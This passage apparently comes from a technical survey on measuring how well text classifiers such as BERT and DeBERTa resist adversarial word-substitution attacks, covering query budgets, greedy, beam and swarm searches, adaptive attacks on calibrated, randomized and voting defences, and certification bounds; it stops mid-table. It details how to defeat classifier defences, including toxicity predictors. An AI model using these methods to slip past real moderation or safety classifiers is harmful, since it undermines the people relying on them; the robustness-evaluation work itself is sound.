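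A flat curve may mean the search has run out of moves. Greedy search ranked by deletion, for example, would stay at 33.7% on Yelp however many queries the evaluator allowed. Before treating a plateau as the limit of what attacks can find, the evaluator should widen the beam, give the swarm more rounds or particles, and check that the success rate still doesn't rise.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* reports trying beam widths from 10 to 100 and stopping when a wider beam improved the attack's score by less than one point. For fact-checking, this gave a width of 10 against ordinary BERT and 60 against an adversarially trained RoBERTa. The attack also tried 80 substitutes for each word against RoBERTa, compared with 30 against BERT, so each step could examine 4,800 texts instead of 300. A budget that is ample for an undefended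 model can be far too small for a defended one, although RoBERTa got the narrower beam on the task of spotting biased news.

Their stopping rule has two weaknesses for measuring robustness. The score combines attack success with the similarity of the texts, so it can level off while success is still rising. They also tuned on only 10 to 50 inputs at a time. With 50 inputs, one more success raises the success rate by two percentage points, which makes it hard to tell a real plateau from chance.

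Large query budgets can take a lot of computing time, especially for defences that run the classifier many times per query. For the smoothing defences in their benchmark, Li and colleagues averaged the outputs for 100 altered copies of each AG News story. At 20,000 queries per story, testing 1,000 stories this way would require up to two billion classifier runs, which would take 23 days at a thousand runs a second. Testing 200 randomly chosen stories would take under five days but widen the sampling interval to about ±5.5 points when after-attack accuracy is 20%. For a robustness claim, this is often better than keeping all 1,000 stories and cutting the budget to a fifth, because readers can account for the sampling error but cannot tell how many attacks a short search missed.

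The report should plot accuracy against query budget for each defence, over the full range tested, and note whether accuracy was still changing at the largest budget. It should also include the beam width or the numbers of particles and rounds, and whether repeated texts count as new queries. Readers can then find the accuracy at a low budget if they are interested in a rate-limited service, or at the largest budget if they are interested in robustness.

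### Query-efficient attacks and larger models

Recent work has mostly tried to reduce the number of queries greedy attacks need. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, use fewer queries to rank words. An earlier method, BinarySelect, removes each half of a text in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowers the model's confidence more, and repeats until one word remains. It can overlook an important word in the discarded half. Their hybrid method splits the text into a few parts, then keeps splitting the most influential part until it is small enough to check word by word.

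For example, with three-way splits and a threshold of 10%, the search narrows a 200-word review to parts of about 67, 22 and then seven or eight words. This takes nine queries, and checking the remaining words takes up to eight more, so the search finds its first target word in about 17 queries instead of 200. The overall saving is smaller because the attack must also look for further words and try substitutes for each one.

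Belde and colleagues report reducing the number of queries by up to 25.82%. In their example, an attack on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, took 362 queries on IMDB, compared with 484 for BinarySelect. Ordinary greedy ranking took 425, so the reduction from the usual method was about 15%. On Llama 3, a much larger language model from Meta, the best reduction from greedy ranking was only about 3%. Using fewer queries can also lower the success rate. The version that did best on Llama 3 cut the success rate on IMDB from 90% to 69% against GPT-2, an earlier language model from OpenAI.

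Enhos and colleagues save far more queries by doing most of the search in advance. When they built the dictionary by attacking the target model itself and refined it with 2,000 further attacks, they fooled the model on 99.70% of IMDB reviews with 27 queries each. They report 99.01% with 107 queries for TextFooler and 100% with 104,624 for particle swarm search, though these attacks use different substitutes and constraints. TextFooler's query count is puzzlingly low, since its ranking alone should take more than 200 queries on an average IMDB review.

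The 27 queries don't include those needed to build the dictionary. Enhos and colleagues estimate that a full dictionary for IMDB requires scoring about 250,000 word-substitute pairs. Even at one query per pair, that would add 250 queries per review in a test on 1,000 reviews. An attacker with millions of texts to send could ignore these queries, but an evaluator comparing total effort should count them.

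Extra search has little to gain when a cheap attack already breaks 99% of inputs. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, show how much this can vary even between classifiers under the same attack rules. They compared searches with the same substitutes and constraints on a DistilBERT model for toxic comments and a BERT model for hateful and offensive tweets:

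| Search | Toxic comments: success (queries) | Tweets: success (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by unknown token | 99.27% (48) | 72.23% (48) |
| Beam | 99.68% (659) | 90.07% (442) |
| Genetic | 92.67% (846) | 80.49% (1,026) |

Beam search gained less than half a point on the comments but almost 18 points on the tweets. Bespalov and colleagues nevertheless recommend ranked greedy search as the default because it needs far fewer queries. They then used only greedy searches to test how well adversarial training had protected the tweet classifier, and reported attack success rates as low as 6.08%. Because beam search had gained so much on the original classifier, that figure could substantially understate the remaining weakness.

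None of these newer studies repeats the full 2020 comparison, with greedy, beam and swarm search in one search space, on a model much larger than BERT. Belde and colleagues do test larger models, but only with variants of greedy search. Their results suggest that ranking takes about as many queries on larger models, as ordinary greedy search averaged 430 queries per success on IMDB against Llama 3, almost the same as against DistilBERT. This is because the number of ranking queries depends on the text and not on the size of the model. But the model does affect how many more adversarial examples beam or swarm search would find than greedy search, so the success rates from 2020 can't replace running those searches on the classifier under test.

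## Adapting the attack to the defence

Greedy, beam and particle swarm search all use the same score to guide their search. A defence that makes this score uninformative can therefore defeat all three on the same input without removing any adversarial texts.

Suppose every altered text gets the same score until the label flips. A ranked greedy search that accepts only improvements never keeps a replacement, so it can find only attacks that change a single word. Beam search fills its beam with arbitrary texts, and the particles in a swarm have no best text to move towards. A larger query budget then allows more guesses but doesn't improve them.

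### A temperature change that looks like a defence

Raina and colleagues created such a score deliberately when they made a film-review classifier overconfident. The classifier was DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. It converts its raw numbers for the classes, called logits and written l, into probabilities with

P(c) = e^(l_c / T) / Σ e^(l_i / T),

where the sum runs over all classes i. T is the temperature, normally 1. Lowering it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.82% to 54.35% without changing any predicted label.

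Because the labels are the same, any text that fools the original model also fools the rescaled one. If an evaluator sent the rescaled model the texts that TextFooler had already found for the original, accuracy would fall back to 17.82%. At least 36.53 of the 54.35 percentage points therefore come from the search failing.

The same thing can happen by accident. Some training methods use gradient normalisation, which rescales every update to the same size. Raina and colleagues found that this made their models almost 100% confident. To correct for this, they recalibrated a copy of each model, using the temperature at which its probabilities best fitted a labelled validation set. They ran the attack on the copy and then tested the resulting texts on the unmodified model.

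| Model | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.96% | 17.82% | 17.80% |
| Same model, small temperature | 88.96% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| DDi-AT | 87.90% | 56.54% | 18.36% |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 88.59% | 58.02% | 17.73% |
| ASCC with gradient normalisation | 87.77% | 54.32% | 15.13% |
| Training on texts altered by DeepWordBug | 87.12% | 22.36% | 22.36% |

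The last four rows are forms of adversarial training. Training on DeepWordBug's texts looks the weakest of the four before recalibration. After recalibration it is the strongest, and ASCC drops below the undefended model. The DeepWordBug result itself didn't change, so recalibration doesn't worsen the result of a defence whose probabilities were already usable.

The size of the effect depends on the task. On AG News, a small temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 84.79%. On tweets sorted into six emotions, it rose only from 5.77% to 16.62%.

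### How rounding can hide the difference between texts

Raina and colleagues attribute the failure to the narrow range of the probabilities, which they say gives the attack a noisy signal. For film reviews, this can't be the whole explanation. With two classes,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T)),

where m is the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. At any temperature, a larger margin gives a larger probability. Lowering T squeezes the scores together but leaves the altered texts in the same order, and stepwise greedy and beam search use only the order. With exact arithmetic, they would try the same texts at every temperature. Ranking words by deletion would also give the same result, because it subtracts each shortened text's probability from the same starting value.

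However, Raina and colleagues found that TextFooler ranked words differently on the original and overconfident models. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

Rounding is a likely cause. Classifiers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which round any value within about 0.00000003 of 1 to exactly 1. The probability gets that close once the margin exceeds about 17 × T. At T = 0.1, that is a margin of 1.7, or a probability of about 85% at the normal temperature. A review that starts at 97% then has a score of exactly 0, and so does every altered version that the original model would rate above 85%. The scores therefore can't guide the search until a replacement lowers the original model's probability below about 85%. Words also tie in the ranking, so their order is arbitrary.

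The effect of the opposite change, raising the temperature, also fits this explanation. Raina and colleagues raised it until the model's average confidence was 50.00007%. Just above 0.5, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so a review with average confidence is only about a dozen distinct scores from the point where its label flips. TextFooler still reduced accuracy to 20.98%, which suggests that it can work with a score that takes few distinct values, but not with one that stays the same when words are changed.

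An evaluator could test the rounding explanation by using the wrong class's probability as the score instead of one minus the correct class's probability. The two are equal in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers are far more precise near 0 than near 1. If rounding causes the false gain, this switch should remove most of it, unless the temperature is so low that the wrong class's probability also rounds to 0.

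Temperature can also mislead some searches without any rounding. The simple formula that Yoo and colleagues give for PWWS's ranking multiplies two probability differences, one from the unknown-word token and one from the best substitute. Lowering the temperature doesn't shrink all differences in the same proportion, so the products can change places. Suppose a review starts with a margin of 3.5, or a probability of 97%:

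| Word | Margin with unknown token | Margin with best substitute | Importance at T = 1 | Importance at T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.0063 | 0.00000063 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0081 | 0.00000011 |

At the normal temperature, this formula ranks B first, and B's substitute does far more damage than A's. At the lower temperature, it ranks A first. The original PWWS and TextAttack's version would start with B at both temperatures, because they first pass the unknown-token differences through a softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, which brings the two words' weights much closer together. Temperature does affect TextAttack's particle swarm search, which draws mutations with probabilities proportional to their gains in score.

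With three or more classes, changing the temperature can even change how the altered texts rank. At T = 1, the correct class may have a lower probability for a text with two moderately close rival classes than for a text with one very close rival. At a low temperature, only the closest rival matters, so the order reverses.

### Restoring a useful score

If the evaluator has the logits, the simplest remedy is to search on

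score = (highest logit among the wrong classes) − (logit of the correct class).

This score is above 0 exactly when the label is wrong, and changing the temperature afterwards does not affect it. An evaluator who sees only probabilities can take their logarithms, whose differences equal the logit differences divided by T. This works only if the system returns enough digits. If it rounds to two decimal places, the lost digits cannot be recovered, and the evaluator has to search on labels alone or start from texts that fool a similar model.

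Raina and colleagues tested recalibration as a remedy. Their first method, fitting the temperature to a validation set, needs only ordinary labelled texts. On the overconfident model, it lowered accuracy under PWWS from 59.29% to 20.45%, close to the original model's 20.42%. It did not help with the underconfident model, where accuracy under TextFooler stayed at about 21%. For that model, they ran trial attacks on validation data and chose the temperature that gave the lowest accuracy, which brought accuracy down to the original model's 17.82%. This second method is much slower and sends many near-identical texts, which an operator might notice. They recommend running at least the first method in every evaluation.

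Gains in robustness can remain after recalibration. Training DeBERTa at a temperature of 200, which pushes the logits of different classes further apart, raised its recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 18.79% to 26.83%. But on AG News, training at a temperature of 20 lowered recalibrated accuracy from 29.46% to 23.50%.

### Defences that use randomness

A defence that adds noise or masks random words can return a different score each time it receives the same text. The search may then keep a poor replacement because of a lucky draw and discard a good one. If two altered texts differ by d in their true average score, and single scores vary with a standard deviation of σ, the chance of preferring the worse text after n queries to each is roughly

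Φ(−d√n / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 0.02 and σ = 0.1, the search picks the worse text 44% of the time from single queries, 24% of the time from averages over 25 queries and 8% of the time from averages over 100. A real search compares far more than two texts. Among 100 equally good candidates, the luckiest would appear about 0.25 better than average, over ten times the difference the search is trying to detect.

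Averaging over 100 queries also means the attack needs 100 times as many queries. An evaluator can reduce this number by scoring every candidate a few times and repeating the measurement only for those that score best. Using the same random draws for all candidates, such as masking the same positions in each, also helps because much of the noise then cancels out. In TextAttack, the averaging has to be done inside the function that calls the victim model, because the cache returns the old score for a repeated text.

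Noise can make a defence look worse as well as better. If the victim model mislabels a harmless text in 1% of draws, an attack that makes 500 queries and stops at the first wrong label has a 99.3% chance of appearing to succeed. The evaluator should therefore test each successful text on fresh draws and count it as a break only if it meets a rule fixed in advance, such as a wrong label in most of 100 draws.

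*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence of this kind. The defence adds random noise inside the network, masks words that strongly influence the answer, and takes a vote over several runs. Under TextFooler, BERT's accuracy on IMDB was 56.40% with the defence and 5.90% without it. Moon and colleagues give reasons to expect real robustness, including a proof that the noise stabilises the smoothed model's answer within a certain distance in vector space. But they also argue that the randomness makes it harder for an attacker to estimate the best direction towards a wrong label, which would raise the measured accuracy even if the model were no more robust.

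Varying the number of samples in the vote can help separate these effects. More samples make the score steadier and so easier for the search to follow. If accuracy under attack falls as the number of samples rises, the noise was probably keeping the search from finding adversarial texts. An increase in accuracy is harder to interpret, since a larger vote may also classify more accurately.

Voting also makes the search harder, because a defence that returns the share of votes from ten copies has only eleven possible scores, and a useful replacement may leave the score unchanged. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked an image defence that took a majority vote of three models, they averaged the models' probabilities instead and reduced accuracy to 1.5%. A text search can also use a smoother score like this, but the evaluator must check the texts it finds against the real vote.

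Tramèr and colleagues also show that averaging gradients can strengthen an attack. One image defence mixed each input with random other images and averaged the predictions. Its developers had tried to adapt their attack by averaging several finished adversarial images. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients over many random mixtures at every step, which cut accuracy from 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence. Another defence, which discarded random pixels and reconstructed the image, kept 15% accuracy despite averaging. Removing the reconstruction step from the test did not improve the attack, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the underlying model had become somewhat robust.

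### Attacks replayed from an undefended model

Some evaluators attack the undefended model, save the altered texts and then feed them to the defended one. This takes little compute, but the search is not adapted to the defence. A typical attack also stops as soon as the label flips, so the original model only narrowly misclassifies many of the saved texts, and almost any further change to them may restore the correct label.

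Swenor and Kalita (2022), in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models*, tested a defence this way. It splits a review into sentences and makes seven copies of each, with five random changes per copy. A change may correct a spelling, substitute a synonym or delete a word. The system then classifies every copy and takes a majority vote. Swenor and Kalita generated attack texts against a BERT model from TextAttack and ran the saved texts through the defence:

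| Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1% | 83.20% |
| PWWS | 0% | 81.80% |
| TextBugger | 6% | 79.20% |
| BAE | 33% | 80.80% |

The model's reported accuracy before any attack is 80%, so the defended system apparently did better on attacked reviews than the undefended one did on ordinary reviews. After-attack accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy when both figures describe the same system and the same inputs, but the 80% here is for the model without the defence. The search also had no contact with the defended system, so the saved texts were just oddly worded reviews for that system.

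Replay therefore explains how 83.20% could exceed 80%, but the gap may be due to sampling error. Each attack covered only 100 reviews, which gives an interval of nearly ±8 points around 80%. Swenor and Kalita report a standard deviation of 2.48 points over five runs and call the improvement statistically significant, but those runs all used the same 100 reviews, so the deviation reflects only the defence's randomness. It is also unclear whether the defence used the same BERT model as the attack. If it didn't, the altered texts might have lost some of their effect even without the defence.

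The experiment supports only the claim that texts fitted to an undefended model seldom fool this system. To measure the system's robustness, an evaluator would run the search on the whole defended system, average the scores over the system's random changes, and measure its clean accuracy on the same reviews.

Raina and colleagues measured how much replaying attack texts can overstate a model's robustness. They took texts that had fooled the ordinary DeBERTa model and tried them on the overconfident DDi-AT model. DDi-AT's accuracy was 52.47% on the replayed TextFooler texts, compared with 18.36% when they recalibrated the model and attacked it directly.

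Replay can still reveal a broken score. Without recalibration, the direct TextFooler attack on DDi-AT left 56.54% accuracy, so it was less effective than the replayed texts. PWWS and DeepWordBug showed the same pattern. A search that can query the defended model should normally beat one that cannot, so an evaluator who sees the reverse should suspect the score. Replayed texts can also be added to a direct attack with little extra computation, provided they lie in the same search space.

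### Designing an attack for a particular defence

Tramèr and colleagues first read the defence's description and code to find why earlier attacks might have failed. They then build the simplest attack that addresses those reasons, and add complexity only if it fails. In one complicated image defence, only one of four terms had much influence on the predicted class, but the original attack had tried to optimise over everything at once. Tramèr and colleagues targeted the influential term and imitated the scores of ordinary images to pass a final check, which reduced accuracy to 1%.

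An attack can also have a harder goal than it needs. Another image defence had a separate detector for each class but used only the one for the predicted class. Its developers' attack tried to fool every detector. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time, fooled the classifier and that class's detector together, and kept the best result, which lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%. A text attack could do the same by running a separate search for each wrong label.

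Sometimes the score works, but the original attack stopped too soon. One defence trained several models to disagree with one another, and its developers reported 48% accuracy under an attack that took ten small steps. Larger steps cut this to 26%, 250 steps to 10%, and three repetitions to 7%. A different type of attack then broke the remaining inputs. The original attack on this defence needed more search, rather than the better score needed against the overconfident DeBERTa model. An evaluator who doesn't know which problem applies should check the score first, because that usually takes less work.

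Weak attacks can also make adversarial training less effective. Tramèr and colleagues found that combining adversarial training with several defences made models less robust than adversarial training alone. If the added defence stops the training attack from finding adversarial examples, the model does not learn to resist them.

Tramèr and colleagues warn against turning their attacks into a standard set. They argue that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack, an automated collection of image attacks, had been run against four of the defences they studied, and only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. TextAttack's ready-made attacks are therefore a useful first check, but a defence that resists them all may still have a weakness that none of them targets.

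### Planting a mistake to test the attack

An evaluator can check whether an attack is strong enough by running it on a model with a known mistake. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed such a test for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. For each test image, they generate some slightly altered copies and others altered as much as the rules allow, then replace the defended network's last layer with one trained to separate the two groups perfectly. The original image belongs to the first group, so every image in the second group is a permitted alteration that changes the label. They also match the range of the new logits to that of the old ones, because very large or small logits can defeat a weak attack.

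The evaluator then runs the original attack on this modified model. Zimmermann and colleagues pass an evaluation if the attack finds a planted mistake for at least 95% of the test images. Eleven of the thirteen published evaluations they tested failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defences in those failed evaluations. For one of the other two, the attack found a planted mistake for only 4% of images, which led them to a programming error. Fixing the error and using more attack steps lowered the defence's accuracy from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

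Random guessing may also find the planted mistakes, so the test compares the attack with a random search that uses about as many queries. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with a hard version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random search does nearly as well at that point, passing is poor evidence that the attack is strong. Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, random search also succeeded more than 75% of the time. The other used a working attack with the wrong labels, which the test can't detect because the modified model classifies every original image correctly.

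Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient. An attack that fails can still be useful, since four of the improved attacks failed the test but broke their defences.

If the defence uses a detector, the attack has to pass two versions of the test. In one it must find a planted mistake that the detector accepts, and in the other it must find one that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

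The test needs changes for text because there is no smooth distance between words. An evaluator could generate some texts with one or two permitted substitutions and others with the maximum number, then train the new final layer to separate them. The number of planted texts matters a great deal, because even a search that works well on real models may find it almost impossible to reach a single one among quadrillions if nearby texts don't help locate it.

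The DeBERTa experiment already serves as this test. TextFooler broke 71.14% of all reviews on the original model, so the rescaled model is known to fail on those reviews too. When run on the rescaled model, TextFooler broke only 34.61% of reviews, which is at most 49% of the number known to be breakable, so the attack clearly fails the 95% standard.

### Defences that decide when to intervene

Weak adaptive testing is still a problem. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, re-tested six recent defences for CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. All six are applied when the model receives an image and require no retraining. Their reported robustness was high, but they failed under basic adaptive attacks.

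Each of the six defences takes a measurement that it assumes will differ between ordinary and attacked images, and uses it to decide whether to keep or change the model's original answer. The paper introduces CLIP-MAD, an attack that manipulates this difference so that the measurement no longer separates the two kinds of image. In experiments on 13 datasets, CLIP-MAD greatly reduced the robustness of a range of such defences. The paper also reports that evaluators can strengthen existing attacks by combining them with CLIP-MAD.

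*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) defends CLIP with a "counterattack" that alters the incoming image to move its internal representation as far as possible from where it started. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) measures how an image's representation drifts under noise and how unstable the prediction is, then uses these measurements to decide whether to apply a correction and how strong to make it. It reports gains of up to 46.50 percentage points over the strongest earlier defence. Evaluating any defence that uses a measurement to decide when to intervene requires an attack that tries to control that measurement as well as the label.

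Text defences can have the same weakness. The paraphrasing defence by Islam and colleagues, for example, rewrites only texts that look unusual. A standard search selects changes that lower the probability of the correct label, and it may choose rare words that trigger the rewriting. An adapted search would also reward texts that look normal by the defence's measure. If the evaluator can't see that measure, querying the complete system still helps, because texts that trigger the rewriting will tend to score badly.

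### Failures and corrections by type of defence

A defence may belong to several rows of this table, in which case the attack needs all the relevant corrections.

| Type of defence | Likely failure of the search | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Training that produces extreme confidence | Different texts get the same score, or the word ranking changes | Search on logits, or recalibrate the probabilities first |
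| Random noise, masking or smoothing | The search follows lucky scores or stops at a lucky mistake | Average the scores over repeated queries and confirm each success on fresh draws |
| Voting over copies or models | The score stays flat until a vote changes | Search on average probabilities, then check the text against the real vote |
| Input purification | The defence undoes changes that fooled the bare classifier | Send every query through the purifier, and average if it is random |
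| Detection | The search finds wrong labels that the detector rejects | Search for texts that the system both accepts and mislabels |
| Correction of suspicious inputs only | The score ignores the measurement that triggers the correction | Add that measurement to the score |
| Adversarial training | The model resists the attack used in training but not others | Check the calibration, then use different searches and new attack texts |

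## Combining the searches and ranking the defences

Greedy, beam and particle swarm search often break different inputs, even when all three follow the same score. An evaluator who runs all of them on one defence gets three after-attack accuracies, and each may include survivors that another search has broken. The per-input worst case merges the results into one figure by counting an input as broken if any search breaks it:

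after-attack accuracy under the union = (C − number of inputs that at least one search breaks) / N.

This figure is never higher than the lowest figure from any single search. It is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy if all the searches stay within the same search space.

### Running the searches in turn

The cheapest way to find the union is to give each search only the inputs that earlier searches failed to break:

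1. Classify all N test inputs and keep the C that the victim model labels correctly.
2. Run the search that needs the fewest queries, usually greedy search with word ranking, on all C.
3. Pass the survivors to the next cheapest search, and continue until every search has run.
4. Divide the number of inputs that survive all the searches by N.

The order of the searches changes the amount of computation but not the result, provided that the victim model is deterministic and the swarm search uses the same seed for a given input wherever that search comes in the order.

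Suppose a defence classifies 900 inputs correctly, and greedy, beam and particle swarm search take 200, 5,000 and 20,000 queries per input, respectively. Running all three on every input would take 22.7 million queries. If each search runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break, and greedy search breaks 400 inputs and beam search another 120, then beam search runs on 500 inputs and swarm search on 380. This reduces the total to about 10.3 million queries. The saving is usually smaller in practice, because the remaining inputs tend to be those on which a search runs to the end without success.

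Running the searches in turn gives the union but not the success rate of each search. In this example, the swarm might break 140 of the 380 inputs it receives (37%), but 600 of all 900 (67%), because it would also break most of the inputs that the other searches had already broken. Reporting 37% as the swarm's success rate would make it look like a poor search.

To report each search as well as the union, the evaluator has to run every search on all C inputs. If that takes too much compute, the evaluator can estimate a search's total from a sample. Suppose the earlier searches broke 520 inputs and the swarm broke 140 of the rest. The evaluator could then run the swarm on 100 randomly chosen inputs from the 520. If it breaks 88 of them, its estimated total is 140 + 0.88 × 520, or about 598.

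Combining searches also combines their errors, such as counting an invalid text or a chance mistake by a randomised defence as a success. The evaluator needs to check every search's successes for both problems.

Readers can't calculate the union from the totals for each search. If three searches break 400, 500 and 600 of the same 900 inputs, together they could break anywhere from 600 to all 900. Authors therefore need to publish either the union or each search's result on every input.

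### An example in which two defences change places

In this invented example, defences A and B each classify 900 of the same 1,000 inputs correctly before the attack. The evaluator runs all three searches in full and in the same search space.

| Search | Inputs broken (A, B) | Attack success rate (A, B) | After-attack accuracy (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 400, 480 | 44.4%, 53.3% | 50.0%, 42.0% |
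| Beam | 500, 520 | 55.6%, 57.8% | 40.0%, 38.0% |
| Particle swarm | 600, 540 | 66.7%, 60.0% | 30.0%, 36.0% |
| Union | 660, 570 | 73.3%, 63.3% | 24.0%, 33.0% |

Defence A leads by 8 percentage points under greedy search and by 2 under beam search, while defence B leads by 6 under particle swarm search and by 9 under the union. Within each row, the ranking is the same on both robustness measures because the two defences have the same clean accuracy.

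Sampling error could explain only the difference under beam search. Treating the results as if they came from separate samples gives these 95% intervals for A's lead in after-attack accuracy:

| Search | A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 8 points | 3.6 to 12.4 |
| Beam | 2 points | −2.3 to 6.3 |
| Particle swarm | −6 points | −10.1 to −1.9 |
| Union | −9 points | −12.9 to −5.1 |

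Because both defences faced the same inputs, McNemar's test is more appropriate. It uses the number of inputs on which the defences differ, which can't be calculated from the totals but can't exceed the sum of the two defences' survivors. Under greedy search this sum is 500 + 420 = 920, so z is at least 80 / √920 = 2.6. The same calculation gives at least 2.3 for the swarm and 3.8 for the union. All three differences are therefore significant, however much the survivors overlap. The difference under beam search is significant only if the defences differ on no more than 104 inputs.

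A's lead under greedy search is statistically significant but misleading about robustness. Greedy search missed 260 of the 660 inputs known to be breakable under A (39%), compared with 90 of 570 under B (16%). This could happen if A's training removed most weaknesses to single substitutions but left many combinations of substitutions that fool the model.

The effect of these misses on the ranking is simple to calculate:

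A's lead under one search = A's lead under the union + (share missed for A − share missed for B),

where both shares are out of all 1,000 inputs. For greedy search this gives −9 + (26 − 9) = 8 points, for beam search −9 + (16 − 5) = 2, and for the swarm −9 + (6 − 3) = −6. A weak search does no harm to the comparison if it misses equally many breakable inputs for both defences. It changes the gap when it misses more for one than for the other.

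The same equation holds if we replace the union with true robust accuracy. B's 9-point lead would disappear if all three searches had missed 90 more breakable inputs for B than for A. More searches can make this less likely, but to rule it out we would have to prove that some of the inputs that no search broke for B are robust.

### Lower bounds from certification and exhaustive search

Certification can supply that proof for individual inputs. Besides the boxes that Jia and colleagues calculate, one approach limits how fast the network's outputs can change. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, use a table of such limits, which they call a Growth Bound Matrix. Its entry M(i, j) is at least as large as the fastest rate at which output i can change when coordinate j of the input vectors changes. If a substitution shifts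 each coordinate j by δ(j), then

change in output i ≤ Σ M(i, j) × |δ(j)|,

where the sum runs over all coordinates.

Suppose the matrix covers a whole two-class classifier, which gives the correct class a raw score of 3.0 and the wrong class 1.0. If no permitted combination of substitutions can move either score by more than 0.6, the correct class scores at least 2.4 and the wrong class at most 1.6, so the label can't flip and the input is certified. If the limit is 1.2 instead, the two ranges overlap and certification fails, although the model may still be robust on that input.

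Certified accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds. It gives

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ after-attack accuracy under the union,

provided that the proof and the searches cover the same search space.

This inequality can help identify mislabelled results. Bouri and Saoud claim 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on the IMDB film reviews, about 16.7 points above interval bound propagation (IBP), the method that Jia and colleagues use. Both numbers match the accuracy of a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions, under a particle swarm attack, which was 84.3% with Bouri and Saoud's method and 67.6% with IBP. The 84.3% therefore appears to be an after-attack accuracy, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. PWWS reduced the accuracy of the same model to 76.8%, so a valid certified accuracy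 that covered PWWS's substitutions could not exceed 76.8% on the same inputs.

Exhaustive search gives a lower bound on robust accuracy without any special training or analysis of the network. The evaluator selects the survivors with few permitted versions and tries every version. Suppose 120 of B's 330 survivors are short enough for this, and B mislabels at least one version of ten of them. The other 110 are robust, so B's true robust accuracy on the 1,000 inputs is at least 11.0%. The ten new failures lower the upper bound from 33.0% to 32.0%.

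The evaluator can combine exhaustive search and certification by counting an input as proven robust if either method succeeds. If certification also covered 145 of the 210 longer survivors, B would have 255 proven inputs, or 25.5%. A's true robust accuracy is at most 24.0%, so B would be more robust on this test set, and no later search could change that. With only the 110 inputs from exhaustive search, the evaluator can't prove which defence is more robust.

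Some published tests use rules strict enough for exhaustive search on many inputs. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, let TextFooler change at most 15% of the words in SST-2 sentences, with up to 50 substitutes per word. The sentences average 17 words, so if the limit rounds down, the attack may change two. The number of altered texts is then at most

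17 × 50 + 136 × 50² = 340,850,

where 136 is the number of pairs of words. Similarity limits would remove many of these. Even without them, a computer making a thousand queries a second would need less than six minutes per sentence. A 40-word sentence may have six changes, which puts a complete check out of reach.

The check has to cover every change the attacker is allowed to make. If the attacker may change five words, trying all one-word and two-word changes does not establish true robust accuracy.

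### The gap between BERT and an LSTM

In the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, which holds the search space fixed, the choice of search can greatly change the gap in attack success rate between two models. On the MR film reviews with HowNet substitutes, greedy search with words ranked by deletion broke 53.6% of reviews for BERT and 80.2% for the LSTM, a gap of 26.6 points. Particle swarm search broke 82.4% and 89.0%, a gap of 6.6 points.

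The table gives the attack success rate on the LSTM minus the rate on BERT, in percentage points, for all six combinations of dataset and substitutes tested on both models.

| Texts and substitutes | Ranked greedy (deletion) | Stepwise greedy | Beam, width 8 | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, HowNet | 26.6 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| MR, WordNet | 18.0 | 14.8 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| MR, word vectors | 19.2 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
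| Yelp, HowNet | 3.3 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Yelp, WordNet | 21.0 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 9.5 |
| Yelp, word vectors | 15.4 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 7.7 |

BERT's advantage over the LSTM looks larger under ranked greedy search than under the swarm in every row. But the attack succeeded more often on the LSTM in all 60 comparisons, which cover ten searches on each of six combinations. Even the 6.6-point gap exceeds sampling error, which is a little over 4 points either way for 500 reviews.

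Part of the shrinkage is unavoidable when success rates approach 100%. On MR with HowNet, ranked greedy search left only 19.8% of reviews unbroken for the LSTM, so a better search had little left to gain. Comparing the shares of unbroken reviews avoids some of this problem. BERT's share was 2.3 times the LSTM's under ranked greedy search and 1.6 times under particle swarm search, so its relative advantage also shrank.

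BERT and the LSTM are different kinds of network, though, and neither has a defence. Two defences built on the same BERT model might differ less in true robustness, and then a much smaller difference in missed inputs could reverse their ranking.

### Rankings that change with the substitutes

Published rankings of defences do reverse between attacks, but usually the attacks also differ in their substitutes. In the TextDefender benchmark, Li and colleagues tested ten existing defences and their own FreeLB++ with three greedy attacks. These are the after-attack accuracies on AG News for undefended BERT and four of the defences:

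| Defence | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
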